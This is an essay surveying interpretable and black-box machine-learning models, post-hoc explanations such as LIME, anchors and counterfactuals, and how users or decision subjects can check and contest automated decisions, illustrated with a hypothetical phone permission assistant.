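# Interpretable and black-box models in systems that decide for their users

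## What makes a model interpretable, and what it means to decide for a user

Machine learning builds software by fitting a model to past examples instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. A model is a function that takes inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as the chance that the applicant will repay. Models range in size from ones that fit on an index card to ones with billions of numbers. Software that contains a model can act on the output without waiting for anyone. It can send a message, buy a ticket or let an app read a phone's contacts, and the user may only find out afterwards.

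If she then wants to check what it did, she needs to see the basis of the decision, meaning the inputs, rules, weights and assumptions that produced it. How easily she can do that depends on the model. An *interpretable model* is one whose designers have limited its form so that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. A *black box* is a model that people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Owners of black boxes often attach a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method or the system itself produces afterward.

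### Complexity and secrecy

Both definitions follow the computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and much of the later literature has kept them. "Limiting the form" has an exact meaning when the model consists of logical rules. The designer picks a family of models, such as all lists of if-then rules, and has a computer search it for the model *f* that makes this sum smallest:

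(share of training examples that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*)

Size here is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each additional rule. At λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. If a designer sets λ to zero, the search no longer penalizes length and may return a model with hundreds of rules.

A model can be hard to understand because it is complex or because it is secret. Outsiders at least know which variables a complicated public model uses and can study its parts, but they may not even be able to run a test case through a simple secret one. Rudin's example of a simple secret model is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published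 it, though with more than 130 inputs it would take time to read. An owner who wants to sell a secret model also has a reason to make it longer and more complex, since outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very short one.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) usefully separates a model's form from a reader's access to it. It treats interpretability as mainly a feature of form, with separate questions about whether anyone can query the model, whether its owner has released the code, and whether documentation exists. A person checking a decision needs both an interpretable form and access, because even a one-page formula is no use to her if the company that holds it won't show it.

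### The common interpretable forms

A *scoring system* gives points for a few facts and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce one that doctors can use to screen for sleep apnea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A patient screens positive above 1 point. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she goes for a test. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and screen negative. Recalculating the score in one's head is easy because the points are small whole numbers rather than weights like 53.2 and −61.8.

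A *rule list* is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. Its rules, in order, predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. If no rule fits, it predicts no arrest.

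A *decision tree* arranges the same kind of logic as branching questions. A hospital might use one to choose treatments, where each answer leads either to another question or to an endpoint that names a drug. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) points out that every path from the first question to an endpoint is an if-then rule. Anyone can therefore rewrite a tree as rules.

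An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

The *x*'s are the inputs, each *f* is the curve for one of them, β₀ is a starting value, and E[*y*] is the model's estimate. The function *g* is a fixed conversion; for yes-or-no questions, it puts the probability on a scale where the inputs' effects can sensibly be added. In a model that predicts diabetes, a doctor can see from the blood glucose curve alone how much each level adds to the risk. If every curve is a few steps with whole-number heights, the additive model becomes a scoring system. The standard form is limited because it can only add the separate effects of its inputs. A tree can treat "sensitive data *and* an outside recipient" as a single condition with its own consequence, but an additive model needs an extra two-input term to do this.

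A large neural network has none of these short forms. It passes its inputs through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and most AI agents, has billions of these multipliers. Some companies publish all of them, which removes the secrecy, but the computation is still too complex for a reader to follow why the model produced one word and not another. Researchers have tools for examining the inside of a network, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these tools approximate the network's computation. For example, a sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into simpler features, but recombining them does not exactly reproduce the original activity.

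### How readable, and to whom

A model can take one of the four readable forms and still be too large for anyone to read. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe a rule with a thousand conditions. Its grammar is perfect and every condition may have a clear meaning, but no human could use it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already concluded that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

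Interpretability comes in degrees. Rudin's spectrum runs from models where a person understands how all the variables work together to models with a single light restriction, for instance that the predicted risk must never fall as age rises. Where a model sits also depends on how its makers built it. Rudin and colleagues show two decision trees for the same small dataset. A 1984 algorithm produced a tree with 16 endpoints, while a recent algorithm produced a more accurate tree with only 9.

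Whether a model is interpretable depends on its reader as well as the model itself. In a handbook entry, *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol say that a decision tree is interpretable only if it is small and its reader understands both how trees work and the subject the data describe. Guidotti and colleagues add that it also depends on how much time the reader has. A person in an emergency needs something short, while someone handling a loan has time for a longer explanation, and experts sometimes prefer a bigger model because it leaves less out. A user of consumer software presumably needs something short too, having no training and perhaps a minute to spare.

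An applicant may not need the whole model, however. Rudin describes a lending model that consists of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. The lender can show a refused applicant the one ground that applied to her, and that is the reason, whatever the other grounds contain. This works only for refusals, because a loan is approved when no ground applies, and somebody has to read all of them to check that.

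Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that being able to predict a model's output is necessary for interpreting it but not enough to understand its internal behaviour. A user may learn that her phone always turns down location requests from games without knowing whether it reacts to the location, to the games or to the companies behind them. She also couldn't test her guess on every possible input, except in very small models. Even for black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰.

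What counts as readable also depends on the kind of data. For tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of missed payments, designers usually aim for few variables. That goal doesn't suit photographs, because a model that looked at only five pixels would be short but hard to understand. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph, such as the head and throat, with stored parts of training photographs. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so a birdwatcher can look at them and disagree with one.

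### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton's complaint in 2016 was that people called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three things that "transparent" could mean.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every calculation herself, from the inputs and the model's weights, in a reasonable time. She can easily do this with the sleep apnea score. For a tree, simulatability can be measured by the size of the whole tree or by the number of steps needed for one case. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints is far too big to take in at once, but any one case requires answering only ten questions.

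*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has its own meaning. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. An additive model with 200 curves would be too large to simulate by hand, but a doctor could still read each curve. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on such readings. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a weight that looks like a fact about the world can depend on which other inputs the designers included.

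*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton could point to no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts current models by Lipton's three senses, uses it for models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined.

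For a user trying to understand a single refusal, simulatability is the most useful of these properties, followed by decomposability. Algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense matters more to a company that retrains its model every night, since a proof about training doesn't explain why the user's request failed. Lipton also observes that humans have none of the three properties. People explain their decisions, but the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

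### Deciding for a user, and deciding about someone

A *delegated decision* is a decision that a system takes for its user, with the user's authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) explains that people give AI agents short, vague instructions, so the agent's software also determines how to do the work, which actions to take along the way and what to report back. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes limits on the authority of software that operates people's online accounts: the user must be able to withdraw her permission, the software must act as her representative and never as a new account holder, and it may do only what she herself could do and has authorised. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes the same position, based on the law of agency, the branch of law about people who act for others. An agent that fetches a page for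 its user and also collects training data for the company that built it is doing more than the user delegated.

A *decision subject* is a person about whom someone else's system decides. The term comes from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which lists the roles people can have around a machine-learning system. The operator gives the system inputs and receives its outputs, the executor makes the decision, and the decision subject is affected by it. A driver who plans a route on her phone has all three roles. A loan applicant is only the decision subject, because the lender's staff have the other two roles. If the driver delegates to software that acts for her, she still gives the instructions and is affected by the result, but the software makes the decision.

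The lender sets the lending system's goal, which is the lender's profit. That goal may conflict with what the applicant wants, and Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender could worry about applicants gaming a model they understand too well. Because a user sets her own assistant's goal, she gains nothing by gaming it. The vendor therefore doesn't have this reason to hide how the assistant works from her, although it may still want to protect a trade secret.

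The two cases also differ in who bears the harm from errors. If the lender's model wrongly turns down a good applicant, she bears most of the harm; if it wrongly accepts a bad one, the lender loses the money. A delegating user bears the harm from both kinds of error, since a wrong refusal breaks an app she wanted to use and a wrong grant gives away her data. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability. This makes sense between people or firms but fits software on a phone less well, because the software has nothing to lose. As Mittal and colleagues note, delegating users bear the consequences of the agent's actions.

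Decisions also differ in who can undo them. A loan applicant can only demand that the lender reverse a refusal, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accordingly defines contestability as giving a decision subject information she can use as grounds for that demand. A user can often overrule her own assistant, though how much that helps depends on the action. She can reverse a refused permission in seconds, but once an app has copied her contacts, changing the setting does not bring them back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes the same point about programming agents, where a rollback can restore the code while a message the agent sent stays public. The 20 students observed using an agent in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026) seem to have felt this, since they gave it wide freedom on advice and low-stakes tasks but demanded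 confirmation before anything irreversible that other people would see.

A single action can involve both positions. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. An assistant that hands over a contact list decides for its user and also about everyone on the list, none of whom delegated anything to it.

### A permission assistant

Take an imaginary assistant on a phone that answers apps' requests for personal data. It is a scoring system with four features, and it grants a request that scores 1 or more. A hiking app asks for the user's location, and the assistant refuses. The user opens the record of the decision:

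| Feature | Points if true | In the record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app needs the data | +3 | yes | +3 |
| The data is sensitive | −2 | yes | −2 |
| The recipient is a third party | −2 | yes | −2 |
| The user allowed this recipient before | +1 | yes | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **0** |

The sum is right, and 0 is below 1, so the assistant applied its rule correctly. She then compares each line with what she knows. The app does need her location to draw the trail, location is sensitive, and she did allow this recipient last year. But the server belongs to the company that makes the app, so the recipient is not a third party. The assistant recorded it wrongly, perhaps because the server runs under another name. She removes the −2 for a third party, gets 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and concludes that the assistant should have granted the request.

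The score also shows her which errors could have caused the refusal. If the app did not need the data, the total would drop to −3, and if she had never allowed the recipient, it would drop to −1, so only an error in one of the two negative lines could be responsible. Four yes-or-no features make 16 possible requests, and she could work out the answer to each on paper. The assistant grants seven. She would notice that her earlier permission is never enough to get a request for sensitive data from a third party granted, even when the app needs the data. She might decide that one point for permission is too few, but that would be a disagreement with the rule, which correcting the record would not settle.

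Now suppose a black-box model gives the same refusal. She sees "Request denied", perhaps with a line saying that location data is sensitive. That line is true, but it draws her attention away from the mistake. (Rudin's wider objection is that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computed.) She can still overrule the refusal, since it is her phone, but she would be guessing, and the wrong entry would still be there for the next request.

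Her position is somewhat better if the model is complicated but its vendor shows her the inputs. She can then see that "third party: yes" is false. She can't tell from the inputs whether that entry changed the answer, because she has no weights to add up. If the vendor lets her correct it and run the request again, a different answer would show that it did. If the vendor hides everything, the model behind the refusal may be the same four-line sum as in the table, and she has no way to find out.

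## Why an explanation can differ from the basis of a decision

A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a different calculation than the decision it describes. Rudin argues that the two calculations cannot always give the same answer, and that even when they do, the explanation may include a factor the model never used.

### The fidelity argument

Rudin uses "explanation" as most computer scientists did when she wrote, to mean a second, simpler model that copies most of the black box's behaviour. Researchers call such a copy a *surrogate*. In the summary of her argument below, *f*(*x*) is the black box's output on a case *x*, and *e*(*x*) is the surrogate's output on the same case.

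1. Suppose the surrogate is perfect, so that *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible case.
2. The owner could then switch off the black box and use the surrogate, and nobody would get a different decision.
3. People can follow the surrogate, or it would not be an explanation. An interpretable model can therefore do the whole job, and the black box is unnecessary.
4. So if the black box is necessary, the surrogate must differ from it on at least one case.

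If the surrogate is perfect, the owner should use it instead of the black box, and if it isn't, some of her explanations are wrong. This argument doesn't apply to a black box that is just a short model kept secret, because its owner could explain it perfectly by publishing it.

The conclusion is also modest, since a single mismatch in a billion cases would satisfy it and wouldn't matter to users. Rudin gives a more practical example, in which a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong and the reader can't tell which, so Rudin concludes that the reader can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. The 90% figure may even overstate how well the surrogate explains the decisions. If an assistant grants 90 of every 100 requests, a surrogate that grants everything agrees with it 90% of the time but gets every refusal wrong.

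### Explaining a single decision

The argument is weaker when a user asks about a single decision, as users usually do, because the vendor can compare the assistant's output with the surrogate's before showing her an explanation. That comparison would reveal the tenth of cases in which the two disagree. If the assistant refused a request that the surrogate would have granted, the vendor can withhold the explanation or admit that it failed.

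Step 2 also fails for an account that covers only one case. LIME, a widely used technique, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single case. Even if the simple model matched perfectly there, it could not replace the black box, because it does not cover cases outside that neighbourhood. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a comparison that the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez made at a 2022 conference. Someone who sees only small patches of a mountain may accurately observe that each is flat without realising that she is on a mountain.

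Some explanations of single decisions are exactly true. "With €2,000 more in savings, you would have received the permit" is a *counterfactual*, a statement of how different inputs would have changed the output. Anyone who can run the model can test it by changing the figure. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but points out that it does not show how the model combines its inputs, so the recipient can act on it or ignore it but cannot scrutinise it. There are also usually several possible counterfactuals for the same decision. A system might tell a refused applicant for a residence permit to save more money, or to spend more days in the country each year. Both counterfactuals could be true, and whoever chooses which one to give influences what the applicant does next.

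Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too strong for accounts of single decisions. Her separate complaint, that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much, fits them better. Her example is a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced a network's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the map for the answer "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may accurately show which parts of the photograph mattered, but neither shows how the network used them. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) similarly argue that highlighting the regions of a breast scan behind a "high risk" result gives a doctor who disagrees with it little reason to change her mind.

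### A surrogate that names race

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In all the datasets Rudin has worked with, however, age and criminal history correlate with race. A surrogate could therefore reproduce most of such a model's predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule would be a false description of the model, which does not use race.

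Suppose a model predicts arrest for any prisoner with more than three earlier offences. Among 100 prisoners, 50 from racial group A and 50 from group B, 45 people in group A and 5 in group B have more than three. A surrogate that predicts arrest for everyone in group A and nobody in group B agrees with the model on 45 people in each group, or 90% overall. Now suppose a man in group A has more than three offences on file only because the file wrongly includes another person's. Correcting the file would change the model's prediction, but the surrogate's explanation is his race, which gives him no reason to check the file. His lawyer may spend her time challenging the use of race in a model that doesn't use it.

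Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook an explanation of COMPAS, a risk score, for the way COMPAS works. ProPublica's reporters fitted a simple model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She can't be certain because the owner of COMPAS has not published the model.

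The race surrogate can still be useful to a regulator. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, starts from the legal and moral norms that restrict the use of race and sex in predictions. A model can leave race out and still rely on facts correlated with it, and a regulator who worries about that would want to know that predictions of arrest fall mostly on one group. She needs to see that pattern in the outputs, but the man with the wrong file needs the rule that produced his prediction. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would at least warn him that he is reading about a pattern rather than the rule.

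The philosopher Boris Babic has a cruder example, also from the 2022 conference. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk's account fits the data, but so would many others, and it doesn't help anyone understand the judge.

### Explainability and transparency

If an explanation can be understandable and still miss the basis of a decision, "explainable" and "transparent" need separate definitions. In *Making Artificial Intelligence Transparent*, Warner and Sloan (2021) define both terms with regulators in mind. A system is *explainable* if someone can give a human-understandable explanation of why it makes any particular prediction. It is *transparent for a regulatory purpose* if regulators have an explanation of its predictions that is adequate for that purpose. They argue that explainability is neither necessary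 nor sufficient for transparency, so a system can have both properties, neither, or either one alone.

Imagine a regulator who wants to know whether a lender penalises people for living in certain districts.

| | She can answer her question | She cannot answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainable** | The lender publishes a short scorecard, and one of its lines takes off points for the district | Every refused applicant gets a clear reason, such as "too much of your credit limit in use", but the reasons never mention districts |
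| **Not explainable** | Nobody can follow the lender's neural network, but she can re-run past applications with only the district changed, and refusals go up | The network is secret, and she sees only who was approved and who was refused |

The top right cell is close to real practice. Warner and Sloan note that some, if not all, of the major credit reporting agencies will explain a person's rating in a way that meets their definition of explainability. But a reason like "too much of your credit limit in use" doesn't say what the figure is meant to indicate. They presume it is a proxy for whether the person will have enough income and assets to pay. They imagine a woman, Sally, whose rating suffers because she paid to save her daughter's life. An accurate explanation of her rating would not settle whether it was fair.

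The regulator in the bottom left cell does not need explanations of individual refusals because her question is about the lender's decisions in general, and she can answer it from a sample. More ambitious questions soon become impossible to test this way. For example, Warner and Sloan discuss a standard of fairness under which the difference in how a system treats any two people must never exceed the difference between their scores. They calculate that with 2⁵⁰ possible individuals, a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need over a billion centuries to check every pair.

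Only half of the claim that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary applies fully to a person checking her own assistant. Explainability is not sufficient for her, since a clear sentence about a refusal may omit the entry that caused it. The claim that it is not necessary is less useful to her, because she wants to check one decision, and an explanation is adequate for that only if it explains that decision.

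Even an adequate explanation does not show that a decision was right. In *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, Yeung and Weller (2018) distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. An official explains a decision by giving the factors she considered, the weight she gave each, and how she combined them. To justify it in law, she must also show that she had the authority to decide, left out forbidden factors, and reached a result within legal bounds. Yeung and Weller conclude that an explanation is necessary but not sufficient for legal justification. On their account, an official who gives a plausible substitute for her real factors has not explained her decision, because nobody can check it by examining factors she did not use.

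### Explanation as communication

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), the sociologist Elena Esposito argues that an explanation need not disclose the process behind a decision. She builds on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which thoughts don't pass from one person to another and each person makes her own sense of what the other says. When someone asks "why did you do that?", the other person answers with a further message, fitted to what the asker didn't understand. The answer succeeds if the asker can then respond, object or carry on, and it requires no access to the other person's neurons.

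Esposito thinks machines should explain themselves in the same way. The software would answer each user's questions in terms that suit that user, and she expects that the information in the answers would usually differ from what the model used. She sees this as an advantage, because explaining a decision afterward does not require simplifying the model. The philosopher John Zerilli reaches a similar view by a different argument. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, he acknowledges that the field often puts understandable explanations ahead of complete or even realistic ones, and argues that this is broadly right. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call such explanations "fool's gold" and would rather use an interpretable model and accept any loss of accuracy.

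Esposito is right about what people ordinarily do when they explain themselves, and a printout of a billion weights would be useless to nearly everyone. But she also wants users to understand the software well enough to control and possibly contest its results, and an explanation they understand may not be enough for that. In the hiking app example, the permission assistant refused the app because of a wrong entry about its server. If the assistant tells the user that location data is sensitive, the user understands and can even object that she doesn't mind sharing her location with this app. By Esposito's test the communication has worked, but the wrong entry is still there. Esposito concedes something close to this in her conclusion, writing that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the results in the right way. A conversation with the software could still be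 a good way to review a decision if its answers came from the assistant's record.

### The double standard

Human decision-makers are often wrong about their own motives, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent afterwards. A loan officer may be swayed within seconds by how well dressed an applicant is, and sincerely give other reasons. Courts and employers accept these stated reasons all the same. Zerilli and colleagues therefore think critics overrate people when they compare black boxes with people who can give their reasons, and that it is a double standard to insist on seeing the inner workings of software. They think software should give the kind of reason people give one another. If Mary stays in on a Saturday, "she is saving for a house" is a good explanation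 without a description of her brain.

Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, though the experiments don't establish whether this double standard is justified.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human decisions are opaque but denies that human and AI opacity are equally safe. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so people know roughly what to expect from one another even when they can't see the reasoning. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different goals. Hill argues that a person with hidden prejudices will probably be prejudiced in familiar ways, while a model may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways.

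This is a good reply to a general claim about humans and machines, though Hill asserts the uniformity of human thinking more than he demonstrates it. In one respect software is more uniform than human thinking, because a vendor can put the same model on a million phones. That strengthens the case for inspection, since a bad rule would repeat its mistake on all of them.

Delegated decisions can be checked in a simpler way, without relying on a stated reason. Someone who hires a human buyer cannot inspect his brain, but she can ask for receipts, compare them with her instructions, and see which quotes he had in front of him. The counterparts in software are its inputs and rules, which a user can read in an interpretable model. Zerilli and colleagues show that it would be unreasonable to demand the equivalent of a brain scan, but that doesn't mean a user should settle for a stated reason when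 the record and the rule are easy to provide.

### Ends and reliability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a black box problem to solve. She argues that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so they are of little use for solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. In her view, interpretability is one possible solution that people have mistaken for the problem. She would rather discuss directly what interpretability is meant to achieve. If the worry is discrimination, for example, one can test for it.

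Krishnan's complaint about vagueness is fair against the word "interpretable" on its own, but less so against a particular form, such as a four-line scoring system. Her advice about ends is useful here because the user has a specific one: to find out whether a decision was wrong and what made it wrong. A vendor could serve that end without an interpretable model, by showing the inputs and allowing a re-run, but the user would have to be able to find the entry that changed the outcome. Following Krishnan's advice allows more ways of supplying information about the basis of a decision, but users still need that information.

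The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine, would judge a system by whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for years on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than understanding. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless those models bring some benefit that offsets their errors.

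Hatherley and colleagues answer that an accurate system doesn't automatically make patients healthier. A doctor has to interpret its output and act on it, and people are more likely to reject good advice from a system they find opaque. This argument holds for a tool that advises a doctor. It is weaker when software acts alone, because nobody can misread the output before the software acts, though nobody can catch a mistake either. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

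London's argument also relies on institutions that consumer software mostly lacks. Da Silva defends unexplainable medical AI only if its performance is rigorously tested and public bodies evaluate the results. Patients can take a pill without understanding it because a regulator has seen the trials. A trial also needs a way to tell success from failure, such as counting deaths. When software makes a choice about a user's personal data, success mostly means choosing what that user would have wanted, so testers have to rely on users who can recognise a wrong decision.

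Reliability is also an average. Suppose an assistant makes 50 decisions a month and tests show that it gets 98% of them right. Its user can expect about one mistake a month, but she can't tell from the test results which decision it was. The results give her a good reason to choose that assistant over a worse one, but she needs information about a particular refusal to check it.

### What the user may be given

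The hiking app's refusal can be explained in quite different ways. The assistant took off 2 points for sensitive data and 2 for a third party, which left the request one point short.

The assistant could tell the user, "We refused this request to protect your privacy." This reason sounds right, but a vendor could attach it to every refusal, including the mistaken ones, regardless of what the model computed. The user therefore can't use it to find an error.

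Or the vendor could give her a true statement about the model's behaviour: "The assistant would have granted this request if the recipient were not a third party." Here that would lead her to the incorrect entry. But it would be equally true to say: "The assistant would have granted this request if the data were not sensitive." Location is sensitive, so she would probably accept that explanation and look no further. Whether a true statement helps her depends on which one the vendor selects, and a vendor that doesn't know about the error has no reason to select the useful one.

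The actual basis of the decision is the scorecard, with its four entries, their points and the threshold. It shows both entries that count against the request, so she doesn't depend on anyone to choose between them, but she still has to notice that one of them is wrong.

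## What a reviewer needs to know to overturn a decision

A refused loan applicant who accepts that the refusal was right may want an explanation that tells her what to change before she applies again, which researchers call *recourse*. If she thinks the lender made a mistake, she wants grounds for having the refusal reversed, which is called *contestability*. Most technical work on explanations has aimed at recourse. Two papers from 2026 examine how well the same explanations serve someone contesting a decision, and both reach fairly pessimistic conclusions.

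Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that reapplying and contesting a decision call for different facts. Advice on reapplying has to concern things the applicant can change, such as her savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her race. A lender can happily help an applicant reapply, but it may prefer that nobody finds its errors. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, and their definition of contestability requires only the first.

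### Computing an explanation of one decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for both purposes. To find the income at which a lender would have approved a refused applicant, for example, a computer leaves the model unchanged and searches for an altered record *x*′ that makes this sum small:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

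Here *x* is the applicant's actual record, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output on the altered record, and *y*′ is the output she wanted. The first term grows as the output moves away from *y*′, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the actual one. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues calculate *d* by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

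They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The network predicted a below-average grade for one black student with an exam score of 28.0. The search found that it would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. With a cruder distance measure, the search barely changed the exam score and instead raised the earlier grade average from 3.3 to 5.3. The network was the same both times, so the explanation the student would get depended on the designer's choice of distance measure, *d*.

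*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which models a black box around a single case. LIME makes many copies of the case with random parts removed and runs the black box on each one. It then fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the sum might count sneezing and headache in favour of the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a classifier that told Christian from atheist messages with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared almost only in the atheist training messages.

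Suppose the hiking app's request was refused by a black box that behaves exactly like the four-line scorecard (+3 for need, −2 for sensitive data, −2 for a third party, +1 for earlier permission, and a grant at 1 or more). The record has "yes" on all four lines. If LIME uses only this request and the four copies that each change one "yes" to "no", it gives "sensitive" and "third party" a weight of −1 each and the other two lines 0. If it counts all 16 possible requests equally, the app's need for the data becomes the largest factor, at +0.625, and "sensitive" and "third party" get only −0.375 each.

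A LIME explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the designer chooses around the case. Wachter and colleagues criticise LIME for this, using a wavy score curve on which one width gives a rising line and another gives a falling one. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that sampling altered copies of the case, as LIME must, is another source of uncertainty.

An *anchor* is a rule under which the output is almost always the same, whatever the case's other features. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) requires the output to stay the same in at least 95% of altered copies of the case that satisfy the rule. For one lending model, "credit score of 649 or lower" anchored the prediction "bad loan". The search starts with an empty rule and keeps adding whichever condition makes the output most stable. In the hiking case, the assistant refuses 9 of the 16 possible requests.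 It refuses 6 of the 8 requests for sensitive data, and all 4 of those that also come from a third party, so the search stops there. The anchor is "if a request is for sensitive data and comes from a third party, refuse". Unlike LIME's weights, the anchor specifies exactly which other requests it covers.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

To decide whether any of this helps someone contest a refusal, one has to say what a wrong decision is. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define three decisions, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

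- The *normatively correct* decision is *y*, the fact the decision-maker cares about but can't observe. For a lender, *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is 1 if P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > τ, where *x* is the applicant's true features and τ is the cut-off the lender has chosen. It is the best the lender could do with those features.
- The *actual* decision is 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is what the lender has on file.

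Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Among people with one applicant's features, 85% repay, but the model estimates 75%, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but if she would have lost her job and defaulted, it is still normatively correct, by luck. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is good. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside complaints about the aim or the cut-off.

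From these definitions they derive four levels of contestability, with the strongest first.

| Level | What the applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid, and the lender refused her |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features put her above the lender's cut-off, and the lender refused her |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar |
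| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar, though the decision may be right |

Only the top two give the lender a reason to reverse this particular refusal. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

People who expect explanations to help with contesting decisions usually have a case like this in mind. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more helped. Anyone can see that something is wrong when a lender refuses a loan but would grant a slightly larger one.

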